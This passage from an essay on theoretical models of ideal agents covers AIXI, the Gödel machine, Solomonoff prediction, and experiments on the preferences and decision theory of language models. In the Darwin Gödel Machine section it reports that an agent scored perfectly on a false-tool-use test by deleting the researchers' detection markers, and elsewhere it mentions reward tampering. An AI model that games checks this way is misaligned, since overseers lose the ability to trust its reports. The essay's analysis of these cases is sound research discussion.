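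An agent called an "approximation" in this context may still be impossible to run. Self-AIXI removes the search but keeps a mixture over environments, and if that mixture is AIXI's, no program can compute it. Wyeth and colleagues' theorems about Self-AIXI use a reflective oracle, which no program can compute either. Self-AIXI and AIQI show that theorists can define ideal versions of methods that already work. Practice guided theory for AIQI in particular, since programs had been learning without a model for decades before anyone proved that a model-free agent could be close to optimal in every computable environment.

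### The Gödel machine and its namesake

The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber introduced in 2003, starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. Its designer supplies axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its code, what is known about its environment, and the utility it should maximise. The proof searcher looks for a proof that switching immediately to some new code has a higher expected utility than keeping the old code. When it finds one, the machine makes the switch. The new code can replace any part of the machine's program, including the proof searcher.

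If the machine keeps its old code, it continues searching, so it also has to account for the better rewrites it might find by waiting. Suppose a faster sorting routine would save one second a day for 1,000 days and take 100 seconds to install. The net saving is 900 seconds, but the machine still has to prove that switching now beats waiting, because installing this routine might prevent or delay something better. Schmidhuber calls every switch that passes this test globally optimal, though only relative to the axioms and the utility that the designer chose.

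The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever improve. Some useful rewrites cannot be proved useful, as Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem suggests, and the machine never makes them. Everyday improvements are also hard to prove. A programmer might be confident that a better file viewer would help a program fix bugs, but nobody knows how to prove this from axioms about hardware and software.

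*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proofs with tests. Each coding agent in the system is a language model together with the code that gives it tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, and that agent examines its past failures and rewrites its own code. The new version then attempts a set of programming problems. If it still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive. The system keeps even versions that score lower than their parents, because a change that lowers the score at first may lead to a better agent several rewrites later.

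After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in a test based on SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in public software projects. The original agent had solved 20%. On Polyglot, a test that covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a step that chose the best of several attempts. Versions of the system without the archive, or without agents that improved their own ability to make changes, did worse.

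A test is much weaker evidence than a proof. Suppose an agent solves 40% of problems of a certain kind on average. On a set of 50 such problems, it has about a one in ten chance of solving at least half by luck. If the system tries 20 equally good variants, the chance that at least one does this is about 87%. A rise from 20% to 50% is too large to explain this way, but smaller steps along the way may have been luck.

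Agents can also learn to pass a test without doing what its designers wanted. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment that scored agents on whether they falsely claimed to have used their tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims.

Later doubts about SWE-bench also affect the main result. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that the human-checked version of the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that AI models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Memorised answers probably do not explain all of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain, because only the code around the language model changed. But better tools may have helped the model use what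 it had memorised, so the gain could be smaller on unfamiliar problems.

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the idea of a program that rewrites its own code, but it drops the proofs and can't change its underlying language model. No part of Schmidhuber's optimality theorem applies to it. Its results support using tests and an archive to improve coding agents. They don't support the claim that a self-improving machine should wait for a proof, since the system, if anything, made progress because it didn't wait.

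### Credit and blame

When a program derived from a model succeeds, its success may come from the parts its designers kept from the model, the parts they added, or the combination. The simplest way to find out is to change one part and run the program again. Veness and colleagues found that changing the planner made little difference in most of their tests, but they didn't try changing the prior. A version of MC-AIXI-CTW that gave all trees equal weight would have shown whether a preference for simplicity, AIXI's most distinctive feature, was responsible for the results.

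Active-LZ is another reason for caution, because it shows that researchers could arrive at a similar kind of agent without AIXI's universal prior. Like MC-AIXI-CTW, it predicts from recent history with a method borrowed from data compression. It learned more slowly than MC-AIXI-CTW, but it provably acts optimally, eventually, in environments that depend only on recent cycles.

Failures raise the same problem, and in one of Poland and Hutter's experiments the cause is clear. In a game called Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation pays 4 and mutual defection 2. Their program learned to cooperate with an opponent that demands two cooperations in a row when its search depth was nine, but not when it was eight. The failure doesn't count against AIXI, because it was caused by the short search that had replaced AIXI's full planning.

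The cause of the failure against the opponent that demands three cooperations is harder to identify. A deeper search, or a list of opponents with longer memories, might have prevented it. But Cohen and colleagues showed, with their example of a safe and an uncertain action, that even ideal Bayesian agents stop exploring when they expect to lose too much reward by it. The rule of maximising expected reward, which the program kept, may therefore be partly responsible. Nobody can settle the question by running AIXI against the same opponent.

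Supporters of a model can always attribute a program's failure to the parts substituted for the model's own, but they should then apply the same reasoning to its successes. If MC-AIXI-CTW can't handle images because it uses prediction suffix trees, those trees also explain much of why it plays poker well.

A fairer test of AIXI's general plan would use environments that the trees can represent exactly and that always allow recovery from mistakes. Researchers would then lengthen the planning horizon and add simulations, which brings the program closer to a full Bayesian planner for that class. If its results kept improving and it overtook rivals with the same computing time, the plan would deserve some of the credit. If it still fell behind them after its results levelled off, the parts of AIXI that the program replaced would no longer convincingly explain the shortfall.

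## Experiments on trained AI systems

When a program derived from a model succeeds, its success may be due to the parts its designers substituted rather than to the model. Researchers can avoid this problem by proving that any system meeting certain conditions must have some property, then looking for that property in systems that other people trained for other purposes, without deriving them from the model. This works only if a system could lack the property. The best-known claim about rational agents, that they maximise expected utility, does not meet this requirement without added restrictions.

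### The triviality objection

Any behaviour maximises some utility function. Grace (2021), discussing an argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, gives the example of a creature that only twitches on the ground. It maximises a utility function that gives 1 if it does exactly what it does. If an agent in the game with Red and Green presses left, right, right, left for no reason, a function that gives 1 to that exact history and 0 to all others makes every press optimal. Another function would fit equally well if the agent had pressed right four times. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that any history of behaviour is consistent with an agent being coherent. Even the person who pays three dollars to swap C for B, B for A and A for C may be getting what she wants, if she enjoys swapping.

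The objection applies to beliefs as well. Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if it had a utility function and a set of beliefs about the world. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out that it may be possible to assign both to an agent that acts at random, which need not have learned anything. They make a similar complaint about the good regulator theorem of 1970, which supposedly shows that anything able to control a system is a model of that system. Under strong assumptions, the theorem shows only that the controller has a deterministic policy, which could be as simple as always pressing left.

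Researchers can test the claim that an agent maximises a utility function if they restrict the function before they look at the agent's behaviour, for example by requiring it to depend only on a fixed list of outcomes. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, which allow about 35 trillion possible patterns of choices. Only about 3.6 million of these, or about one in ten million, fit a ranking of the outcomes, so an agent whose choices all fit one is very unlikely to be choosing at random. Researchers can also fit the function to some of the choices and use it to predict the rest, which would not work if the function only recorded past choices. Alternatively, they can set the goal themselves and measure how often the agent achieves it.

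Coherence arguments, such as the one about paying for swaps, do not supply these restrictions. A commenter on Shah's post, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, explains that these arguments assume only that an agent does well by its own preferences, whatever those are. An argument for goal-directed behaviour would need a different assumption, such as that the agent is effective at bringing about future outcomes. An agent that fails a restricted test may therefore still be maximising something the researchers left out.

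### What a negative result would show

In Wang's terms, theorems about rational agents belong to closed theories, so no experiment can refute them. An experiment on a trained system instead tests whether the model applies to that system. If a theorem proves that every system meeting certain conditions has some property, and a trained system lacks that property, then either the system doesn't meet the conditions or the measurement was wrong.

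Such a test can still be important because supporters of a model often go beyond its theorems. They may claim that training tends to produce systems that meet the conditions, or that come close enough for the conclusion to hold roughly. Experiments can refute both claims.

### World models in capable agents

Richens and colleagues ask whether an agent can be good at many tasks without learning how its environment works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it can, because the world is its own best model.

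The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to environments with a finite number of states, where the agent sees the whole state, the rules never change, and the agent can reach any state from any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as "reach the workshop, then press the switch", or a choice between such sequences. The agent's failure rate, δ, is the largest fraction by which its probability of success may fall short of the best possible policy's. If the best policy achieves a goal with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it with probability at least 0.72.

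In the proof, a researcher estimates an unknown probability from the agent's choices between pairs of goals. Suppose pushing a lever opens a door with probability 0.7. The agent will push the lever ten times, but first it must press one of two buttons. One commits it to the goal "the door opens at most k times" and the other to "the door opens more than k times". When k is 6, a perfect agent chooses "more than 6", which has a probability of about 65%. When k is 7, it chooses "at most 7", because "more than 7" has a probability of only about 38%. The researcher can infer from the switch between 6 and 7 that the door opens about 70% of the time, without watching the door.

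If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate from the agent's choices, the theorem guarantees that

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

When a result has a probability of 0.5 and a perfect agent handles goals of 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1. Reducing this limit to 0.01 takes goals of 5,001 steps. With 51 steps, an agent that succeeds half as often as it could (δ = 0.5) still gives an error of at most 0.14. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the true probability is 0.001, the perfect agent's error with 51 steps could be 0.006, six times the probability itself.

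An agent that pursues only immediate goals doesn't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover the environment's probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent always chooses optimally. For example, to press the better of two buttons, the agent has to know which one works more often, but not how often either works.

Richens and colleagues trained agents on records of random behaviour in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more training data could handle longer goals. But every agent failed completely on some goals of every length, so none had a worst-case failure rate below 1, and the theorem gave no guarantee about them. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the goals got longer, at about the rate in the theorem.

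The agents didn't meet the theorem's conditions, so a failure of the procedure would not have disproved the theorem. It would have counted against the claim that the theorem is informative about imperfect agents. The procedure's success supports that claim, but only in a tiny environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 probabilities to recover. Even the Pacman game that MC-AIXI-CTW played has far too many states to go through one at a time.

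The theorem shows that the agent "contains" a world model only in the sense that its choices determine one. Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would contain a world model in this sense, although it would do no planning. AIXI, by contrast, predicts and plans by definition. The theorem also requires an agent that accepts many different goals, so it doesn't directly apply to Kim and Lee's AIQI, which pursues a single reward and whose choices under other goals can't be tested.

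A successor paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), covers agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random. The original proof assumed an agent that sees everything and never acts at random, which excludes most robots and language models. The new theorems also apply to less general agents, because the proof needs only goals that combine two different subgoals.

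### Networks trained on random programs

The second line of work concerns Solomonoff prediction, the forecasting part of AIXI. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tested whether standard neural networks can learn something like it by training them on data designed to teach this kind of prediction. The experiment couldn't show that ordinary training leads to Solomonoff prediction, because the data came from the theoretical model.

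Grau-Moya and colleagues generated random programs, ran them on a universal machine, and trained the networks to predict each symbol of the output from the preceding ones. A particular 10-bit program turns up about once in a thousand random draws, and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million. Short programs therefore produce most of the data, in the same proportions as in the universal prior. Solomonoff's predictor is the best possible one for an endless supply of such data.

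Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that a network trained on this data converges to Solomonoff prediction as the amount of data grows and the limits on the programs' length and running time disappear. The proof assumes that the network can represent the ideal predictor and that training will find it. They call these assumptions unrealistic and note that the conclusion follows "tautologically" given them. The theorem therefore shows that the data is suitable for teaching Solomonoff prediction, but doesn't show that any network learns it from the data.

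The experiments used five kinds of network in three sizes. The programs were in a language with seven instructions, and each ran for at most 1,000 steps and printed at most 256 symbols. Nobody can compute the predictions of Solomonoff's ideal predictor, so Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated an upper limit on its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts. If a program with a prior probability of $2^{-50}$ prints a sequence, the ideal predictor's total loss on that sequence is at most 50 bits. All the networks did better than this limit on average, and larger networks did better than smaller ones. But a network that beats the 50-bit limit by losing 40 bits may still predict worse than the ideal predictor, which might lose only 30.

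A separate test used sequences from prediction suffix trees, for which the best possible predictor is context-tree weighting, the method in MC-AIXI-CTW. The largest Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, matched this predictor on sequences of 256 symbols, as did the largest LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time. Both networks had trained on data from such trees. The result therefore shows that a network can learn to average over a large set of hypotheses as a Bayesian would, but not that it can do so for all computable hypotheses.

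On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training, the Transformers failed and the LSTMs did best. Solomonoff's predictor makes a limited total number of errors on a computable sequence, however long the sequence is, so a Transformer that had learned the general method should also have coped with longer sequences. The Transformers may instead have learned patterns common in the output of short programs, such as loops. Grau-Moya and colleagues also found that Transformers trained on random programs did slightly better on tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings, which suggests that some of what they learned was general.

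A trained network can have a nearly perfect average loss and still fall short of Solomonoff's guarantee, which holds in every computable environment. Training reduces only the average loss, so it does little to correct large errors on rare sequences. For example, a 20-bit program produces about one training sequence in a million. If a network loses 100 more bits than necessary on that sequence, its average loss rises by only about 0.0001 bits. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which builds on the 2024 work, examines how robust learned predictors are in the worst case in individual environments, and how they behave after training on a finite number of sequences.

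Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that language models' ability to learn new tasks from a few examples may be a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff prediction. That is possible, but any good predictor trained on varied data would make many of the same predictions, so this ability isn't evidence for Solomonoff's method in particular. If no network had matched context-tree weighting, that would have been just as inconclusive for the theoretical model, because researchers would have blamed the networks or the training, and Solomonoff's theorem would still hold.

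### Do language models have utility functions?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested a restricted version of the claim that an agent has a utility function, a claim that risks being trivial if any behavior can be made to fit it. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. A utility function can represent a model's preferences over a finite list if those preferences are complete and transitive, and researchers can test the model's answers for both properties.

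The same model may answer a question differently each time, so Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility function with random variation, known as a Thurstonian model. Each outcome has an average utility m and a standard deviation s. To predict a choice between outcomes 1 and 2, one first calculates

$$z = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}$$

The cumulative normal distribution then converts z into the probability of choosing outcome 1. A z of 0 gives 50%, and a z of 1 gives 84%. Fitting 500 outcomes involves 1,000 numbers, but there are 124,750 pairs to compare, so the fit could easily have failed.

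Utility functions fitted the choices of larger models better. A model that chose at random between each pair of three outcomes would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices are cycles. The largest models produced cycles less than 1% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also asked about gambles. If $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 has a utility of 0, an even chance of either should have a utility of 0.5, and more capable models came closer to this rule. When the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

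Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. The utilities for OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model's answer to a direct question might contradict this preference, which comes from a curve fitted to many answers.

Another explanation for this consistency is that language models learn from human writing, in which people fairly consistently rank good outcomes above bad ones. A model that reproduces those rankings will have few cycles in its choices, whether or not it has preferences of its own. Mazeika and colleagues think shared training data probably explains why larger models have similar utilities. They argue that the consistency goes beyond repeating scattered biases, but consistency alone isn't enough to tell whether a model has preferences or is accurately summarizing what people write.

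Answers also depend on the wording of the question. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares models' answers to general questions with their choices in specific situations, and varies how it describes the options, for example in a choice between two medical treatments. Such changes should not affect a utility function over outcomes, because "one third of the patients survive" and "two thirds of the patients die" describe the same outcome. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. This corrects for a preference for whichever option comes first, but it also hides inconsistency, because a model that always picks the first option is counted as indifferent.

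In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether seven open-weight models have consistent preferences, controlling for wording, order and labels. They used 50 items in each of four tasks: the populations of American cities, the half-lives of isotopes, the funniness of jokes, and whom to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma. Suppose a model prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. If it has a single ranking and the same kind of random noise affects every item, it must prefer A to C at least 80% of the time. All seven models broke this rule more than chance could explain, even when Chawla and colleagues kept the wording and order fixed.

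This result doesn't by itself rule out the function that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose outcomes A and B have average utilities of 2 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.5, while C has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. Then A beats B 92% of the time and B beats C 58% of the time, but A beats C only 65% of the time. However, no such function allows a cycle in which each outcome beats the next more than half the time. In an example from Chawla and colleagues that looks like such a cycle, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

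Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model draws on several rankings, each internally consistent. If a model uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A two thirds of the time each. A mixture of rankings often predicted new answers better than a single ranking. But DeepSeek-R1 14B needed about four rankings even for half-lives, which are a matter of fact, so multiple rankings may reflect different ways of guessing as well as different values. Google's Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking per task, except for jokes.

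Answers that agree on which of two things is better may still disagree on how much better it is. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models how much a person would pay for various items. If the answers are $30 for one item and $20 for another, the person should be willing to pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers.

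### From preferences to behaviour

The most direct test is whether a fitted utility function predicts a model's behavior beyond its answers to questions about preferences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the earlier measurement on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them, so the earlier result holds for these models too.

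They then asked the same models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. One version offered an outcome that the model had ranked highly, and the other offered one it had ranked low. Three other language models judged the work without seeing which outcome was on offer. The table gives the percentage of decided comparisons that the first version won:

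| Comparison | Wins for the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference. The appeal for effort shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognise it. The harmful outcomes show that the models didn't ignore what their work would pay for.

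Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that preferences motivate a model in other contexts. Another possible explanation is that models have real preferences but don't vary their effort to satisfy them, because developers train them to do their best for whoever is asking. A test that let models choose between actions with different consequences, rather than how hard to work, would help separate the two explanations.

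If Baron is right, even choices full of cycles would not have counted against expected utility theory as a standard for good decisions. The results do bear on the claim that language models come to behave like utility maximisers as they grow. The replication supports this claim for stated choices, with the exceptions that Chawla and Ford and their colleagues found. Zhou and Ackerman's main experiment counts against the stronger part of the claim, that the fitted utilities guide what the models do.

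### Language models and Newcomb's problem

Some researchers ask language models about decision theory. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about problems like Newcomb's, in which an agent's choice carries information about what similar agents or predictors do. According to Epoch AI, which tracks the results, the benchmark has 407 questions with correct answers. Another 130 are about attitudes, such as whether to one-box, and have no correct answer. Random guessing scores 40% on the questions with correct answers.

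*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a study of cooperation between models, reuses these questions to measure how similar two models are. One of its examples, a question with a correct answer, is whether Alice should wear a sleep mask when she faces Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The mask could help her if she would take both boxes after seeing them full but only one without looking. Another example, an attitude question, is whether two exact copies should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

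The post *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* summarises the main finding of 2024, that models which did better on the questions with correct answers, and on general tests of ability, were more likely to one-box. Later informal tests are consistent with this. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* found that every model its author tried chose one box. The first post tested models from early 2026 and found that they one-box and also smoke in the smoking lesion problem, the pair of answers that Yudkowsky and Soares defend.

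More capable models may favour one-boxing because their training data included more writing by its supporters, or because their training favoured cooperation, rather than because better reasoners discover the better theory. A model's answer may also differ from its behaviour, and according to the second post, the reasons a model gives may not be its actual reasons. None of the models in that test cited functional decision theory, and some explicitly preferred evidential decision theory.

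The scoring has problems too. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a discussion of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, describes a question about whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer if it notices that their program will produce an agent that follows causal decision theory. Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times. That counts as a causal answer, although someone could answer "No" without accepting causal decision theory.

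The models' choices in Newcomb's problem aren't evidence for or against functional decision theory as an account of what agents should do, even if they all choose the same way. The answers show at most which theory the models apply or repeat, and training can easily change that. The research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was trained on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy earned 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 2 and the cooperator lost 1.

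The training graded each answer by its average score against the others in a group of 16, then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average. Suppose 12 answers cooperate and 4 defect. A cooperating answer averages about 0.47 against the other 11 cooperators and 4 defectors. A defecting answer averages 1.6 against 12 cooperators and the other 3 defectors. The group's average is 0.75, so training makes defection more likely, even though each answer would score 1 if all 16 cooperated.

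After 70 steps of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers changed from evidential to causal and 2 changed the other way. Kimi expressed the new attitude on some questions but not others. When the researchers asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy in a prisoner's dilemma, Kimi never said yes in 20 attempts before training, but did in 18 of 20 afterwards. When they asked whether LessWrong, a forum whose members often favour one-boxing, recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, Kimi never said yes before or after training.

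## How earlier theories without machines fared

Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which described engines that already worked. AIXI is closer to theories that described an ideal code, player or learner before anyone could build a good one. Some of these theories helped builders for decades, but another gave guarantees that were nearly useless for the machines people eventually built.

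### A limit that engineers could measure

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, worked out how fast a noisy channel can carry information. Suppose a channel flips each bit with probability 0.11. Sending every bit three times and taking the majority lowers the error rate to about 3.4%, but the message takes three times as long. More repetition removes more errors and slows the message further, so near-perfect accuracy seems to require giving up almost all of the speed.

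Shannon proved that it doesn't have to. Every channel has a capacity. At any rate below the capacity, some code makes errors as rare as desired, and at any rate above it, no code can. If a channel flips bits with probability p, its capacity in message bits per transmitted bit is

$$C = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

For p = 0.11, this is 0.5, so a good code needs to send only slightly more than two bits for each bit of the message. Shannon gave a similar formula for channels such as telephone lines. A line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry about 30,000 bits per second.

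The proof doesn't identify a practical code. Shannon showed that codes chosen at random have a tiny average error rate, so at least one of them must be good. But decoding a 1,000-bit message by comparing the signal with every possible message would take more than $10^{300}$ comparisons. In 1948, a practical code near capacity was therefore much like Russell and Subramanian's best chess program for an eight-megabyte computer, which exists although nobody knows what it is.

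Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima came close to Shannon's limit in 1993 with turbo codes. A turbo code encodes a message twice with simple codes, shuffling the bits before the second encoding. The receiver's two decoders repeatedly exchange estimates of the probability that each bit is a 1. In simulations, about one bit in 100,000 was wrong when the signal was 0.7 decibels above the limit, or about 17% more power than the theoretical minimum.

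Engineers had been able to use Shannon's limit for 45 years, even though his theorem didn't supply this design. They could measure a channel's bandwidth and noise, calculate its capacity and work out how much a better code might gain. A better code could save up to half the power in a system that used twice the minimum, but further work on the code was hardly worthwhile if the system used only 1% more than the minimum.

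The general-purpose computer also began as a theory. Nguyen traces the idea to Charles Babbage and Ada Lovelace in the 19th century and to Alan Turing. Turing published his formal definition in 1936, more than ten years before the first electronic computers that stored their own programs. He also proved that no single program can decide, for every program, whether it will halt, a result that applies to every computer built since.

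### Perfect chess

Shannon used an ideal differently in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He pointed out that chess games must end, so with best play every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. In principle, a program could label the final positions and work backwards to find a perfect move.

Shannon estimated that one move by each player allows about 1,000 combinations and that a typical game lasts about 40 pairs of moves. This gives $1{,}000^{40}$, or $10^{120}$, variations. A computer that examined a billion billion of them every second would need about $3 \times 10^{94}$ years.

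He then described a program that could run. It searches a few moves ahead and estimates how good each resulting position is, counting 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for other features. It then works backward to choose a move, as the perfect player does, but starts from these estimates instead of final results.

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov using the same general plan. It also needed special hardware that examined about 200 million positions per second, and ideas that weren't in the definition of perfect play, such as alpha-beta pruning. The definition was still useful because programmers could apply its central calculation to a small part of the game and judge the result by playing matches.

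MC-AIXI-CTW similarly keeps AIXI's general plan, but chess programmers had two advantages over its designers. They knew the rules exactly, and strong players could tell them roughly what a good position looked like. An agent in an unknown environment has to learn both.

### Guarantees that were true but too loose

Statistical learning theory studies when a program that does well on its training examples will also do well on new ones, which researchers call generalising. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed much of its foundation around 1970, decades before anyone trained large neural networks. A simple version of its guarantees is

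$$\text{error on new examples} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here N is the number of rules the program could learn, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The ln N term appears because a program that can choose among more rules is more likely to find one that fits the examples by luck.

Suppose a program can learn any rule that fits in 100 bits, so N is $2^{100}$. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the error on new examples is at most 2.7 percentage points above the training error. For a neural network with 1.6 million adjustable numbers of 32 bits each, the same formula gives a limit of about 1,900 percentage points, which is true but useless because no error rate can exceed 100%.

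Theorists had subtler ways to measure a network's flexibility, but Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017) that flexibility could not alone explain how well a network performs on new data. They trained networks on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, then again with random labels, so a frog might be labeled a truck. One network learned either set of labels perfectly. It classified about 86% of new photographs correctly after training on the true labels, but only about 10%, no better than guessing, after training on the random ones.

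A guarantee that depends only on the type of network, the number of examples and the training error must give the same figure whether the network was trained on random labels or true ones. Because it has to allow for a test error of 90% after training on random labels, it can't explain a test error of 14% after training on true ones.

These experiments refuted the belief that the standard theorems explained why large networks generalise, but they didn't refute any theorem. Researchers could discover this because they could calculate the guarantees and compare them with training results.

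Later work partly repaired the theory by using more information about what a network has learned. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy (2017) trained a network to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They guaranteed that a version with small random changes to its weights would have an error of at most about 16%, and its actual error was about 3%. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues (2024) obtained informative guarantees for language models by compressing the models. Their method favours short descriptions, as AIXI's prior does. But Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter (2019) constructed cases in which a large family of guarantees remains nearly useless, even when the guarantees cover only the networks that training is likely to produce.

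Building a machine does not guarantee a good theory of it either. Code and mathematics specify a neural network completely, whereas a physicist's equations only describe a separate material object. Yet Nguyen finds that deep learning has few theories that predict reliably far from the cases where researchers developed them. Physicists, by contrast, can use the same theory of gravity for a falling stone and the Moon.

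### What separated the useful cases

None of these theories needed an implementation of its ideal to be useful. Shannon's theory of communication helped engineers because they could calculate the limit and measure how far their systems were from it. His account of perfect chess helped because a computer could carry out part of the calculation. Learning theory gave useful guarantees for simple programs, and its failure on large networks was clear because the theory gave numbers.

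Nobody can calculate AIXI's score on the Legg-Hutter measure or how far a given program falls below it. The nearest equivalent to Shannon's limit is the upper bound that Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated for the loss of Solomonoff's predictor, but a network with a loss below this bound may still perform far worse than that predictor.

A list of famous successes can also mislead, because people seldom remember the failed theories. Suppose mathematicians propose 1,000 elegant theories and ten become useful. If later writers remember only those ten, elegance will look like a reliable sign of usefulness, even though 99% of the elegant theories failed.

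This objection came up in a debate about agent foundations, the study of the basic principles of ideal agents. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) writes that he finds it hard even to think of how experiments would be relevant to his research. He compares the field to the theory of computation, where people who have the concept of a computing machine can work out a great deal without new data. A commenter replied that most pure mathematics will never have a practical use, and that people hear only about the part that does. Computation may also have been unusually easy to define exactly.

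Another commenter, aysja, listed discoveries that began with abstract thought, including information theory, Turing machines and Einstein's work on simultaneity. Aysja added that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a few great successes can justify many failures. The first commenter answered that scientists had to test and correct such theories before relying on them.

Aysja is right that a high failure rate doesn't rule out abstract research. But the rate matters when judging a theory that hasn't yet succeeded, because a resemblance to information theory in 1948 is weak evidence that the theory will be as successful. Evidence about the theory itself, such as a calculation that engineers can already use, is much stronger.

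### Solving the problem with unlimited computing first

Defenders of unbounded analysis, the study of a problem as if computing power were unlimited, use Shannon's chess paper as a central example. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, is the best-known supporter of this approach. Its researchers developed logical induction and functional decision theory.

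*Unbounded analysis* argues that people who couldn't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power are confused about what a solution would have to do. The article recommends clearing up that confusion in the simplest possible setting, because practical limits add complications that may hide it.

The article's example of such confusion is Edgar Allan Poe, who argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess. He was writing about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine with a person hidden inside. He reasoned that each motion of a machine follows from the one before, whereas a chess player always has many possible moves. Shannon's outline shows what is wrong with this argument, since a machine can follow a fixed procedure that compares all the moves. Deep Blue's code would have helped Poe far less because it is much more complicated.

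Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, made a related argument in *MIRI's Approach* (2015), which he posted under his forum name, So8res. He asked readers to imagine designing AI without probability theory. Developers might still get quite far with improvised methods, but according to MIRI, they couldn't check whether a system assigns zero probability to some possibilities and so can never learn about them. MIRI's researchers suspected that similarly large parts of the theory of AI were still missing.

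The essay then imagines a computer the size of Jupiter whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Nobody knows how to write a program that would pursue this goal, even with that much computing power. AIXI doesn't solve the problem, because it maximises a numerical reward it receives. Its definition has no place to specify diamonds, and an agent that could tamper with its reward might have no reason to make any.

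This example shows that faster computers alone wouldn't solve every problem in AI, but it doesn't show that the best way to make progress is to solve the version with unlimited computation first. Sometimes the limit on computation is the interesting part of the problem. A reasoner with unlimited time could settle many mathematical questions by calculation, so it would have less need to assign probabilities to the answers. Garrabrant and colleagues got their results by asking what a reasoner should believe before it has finished calculating.

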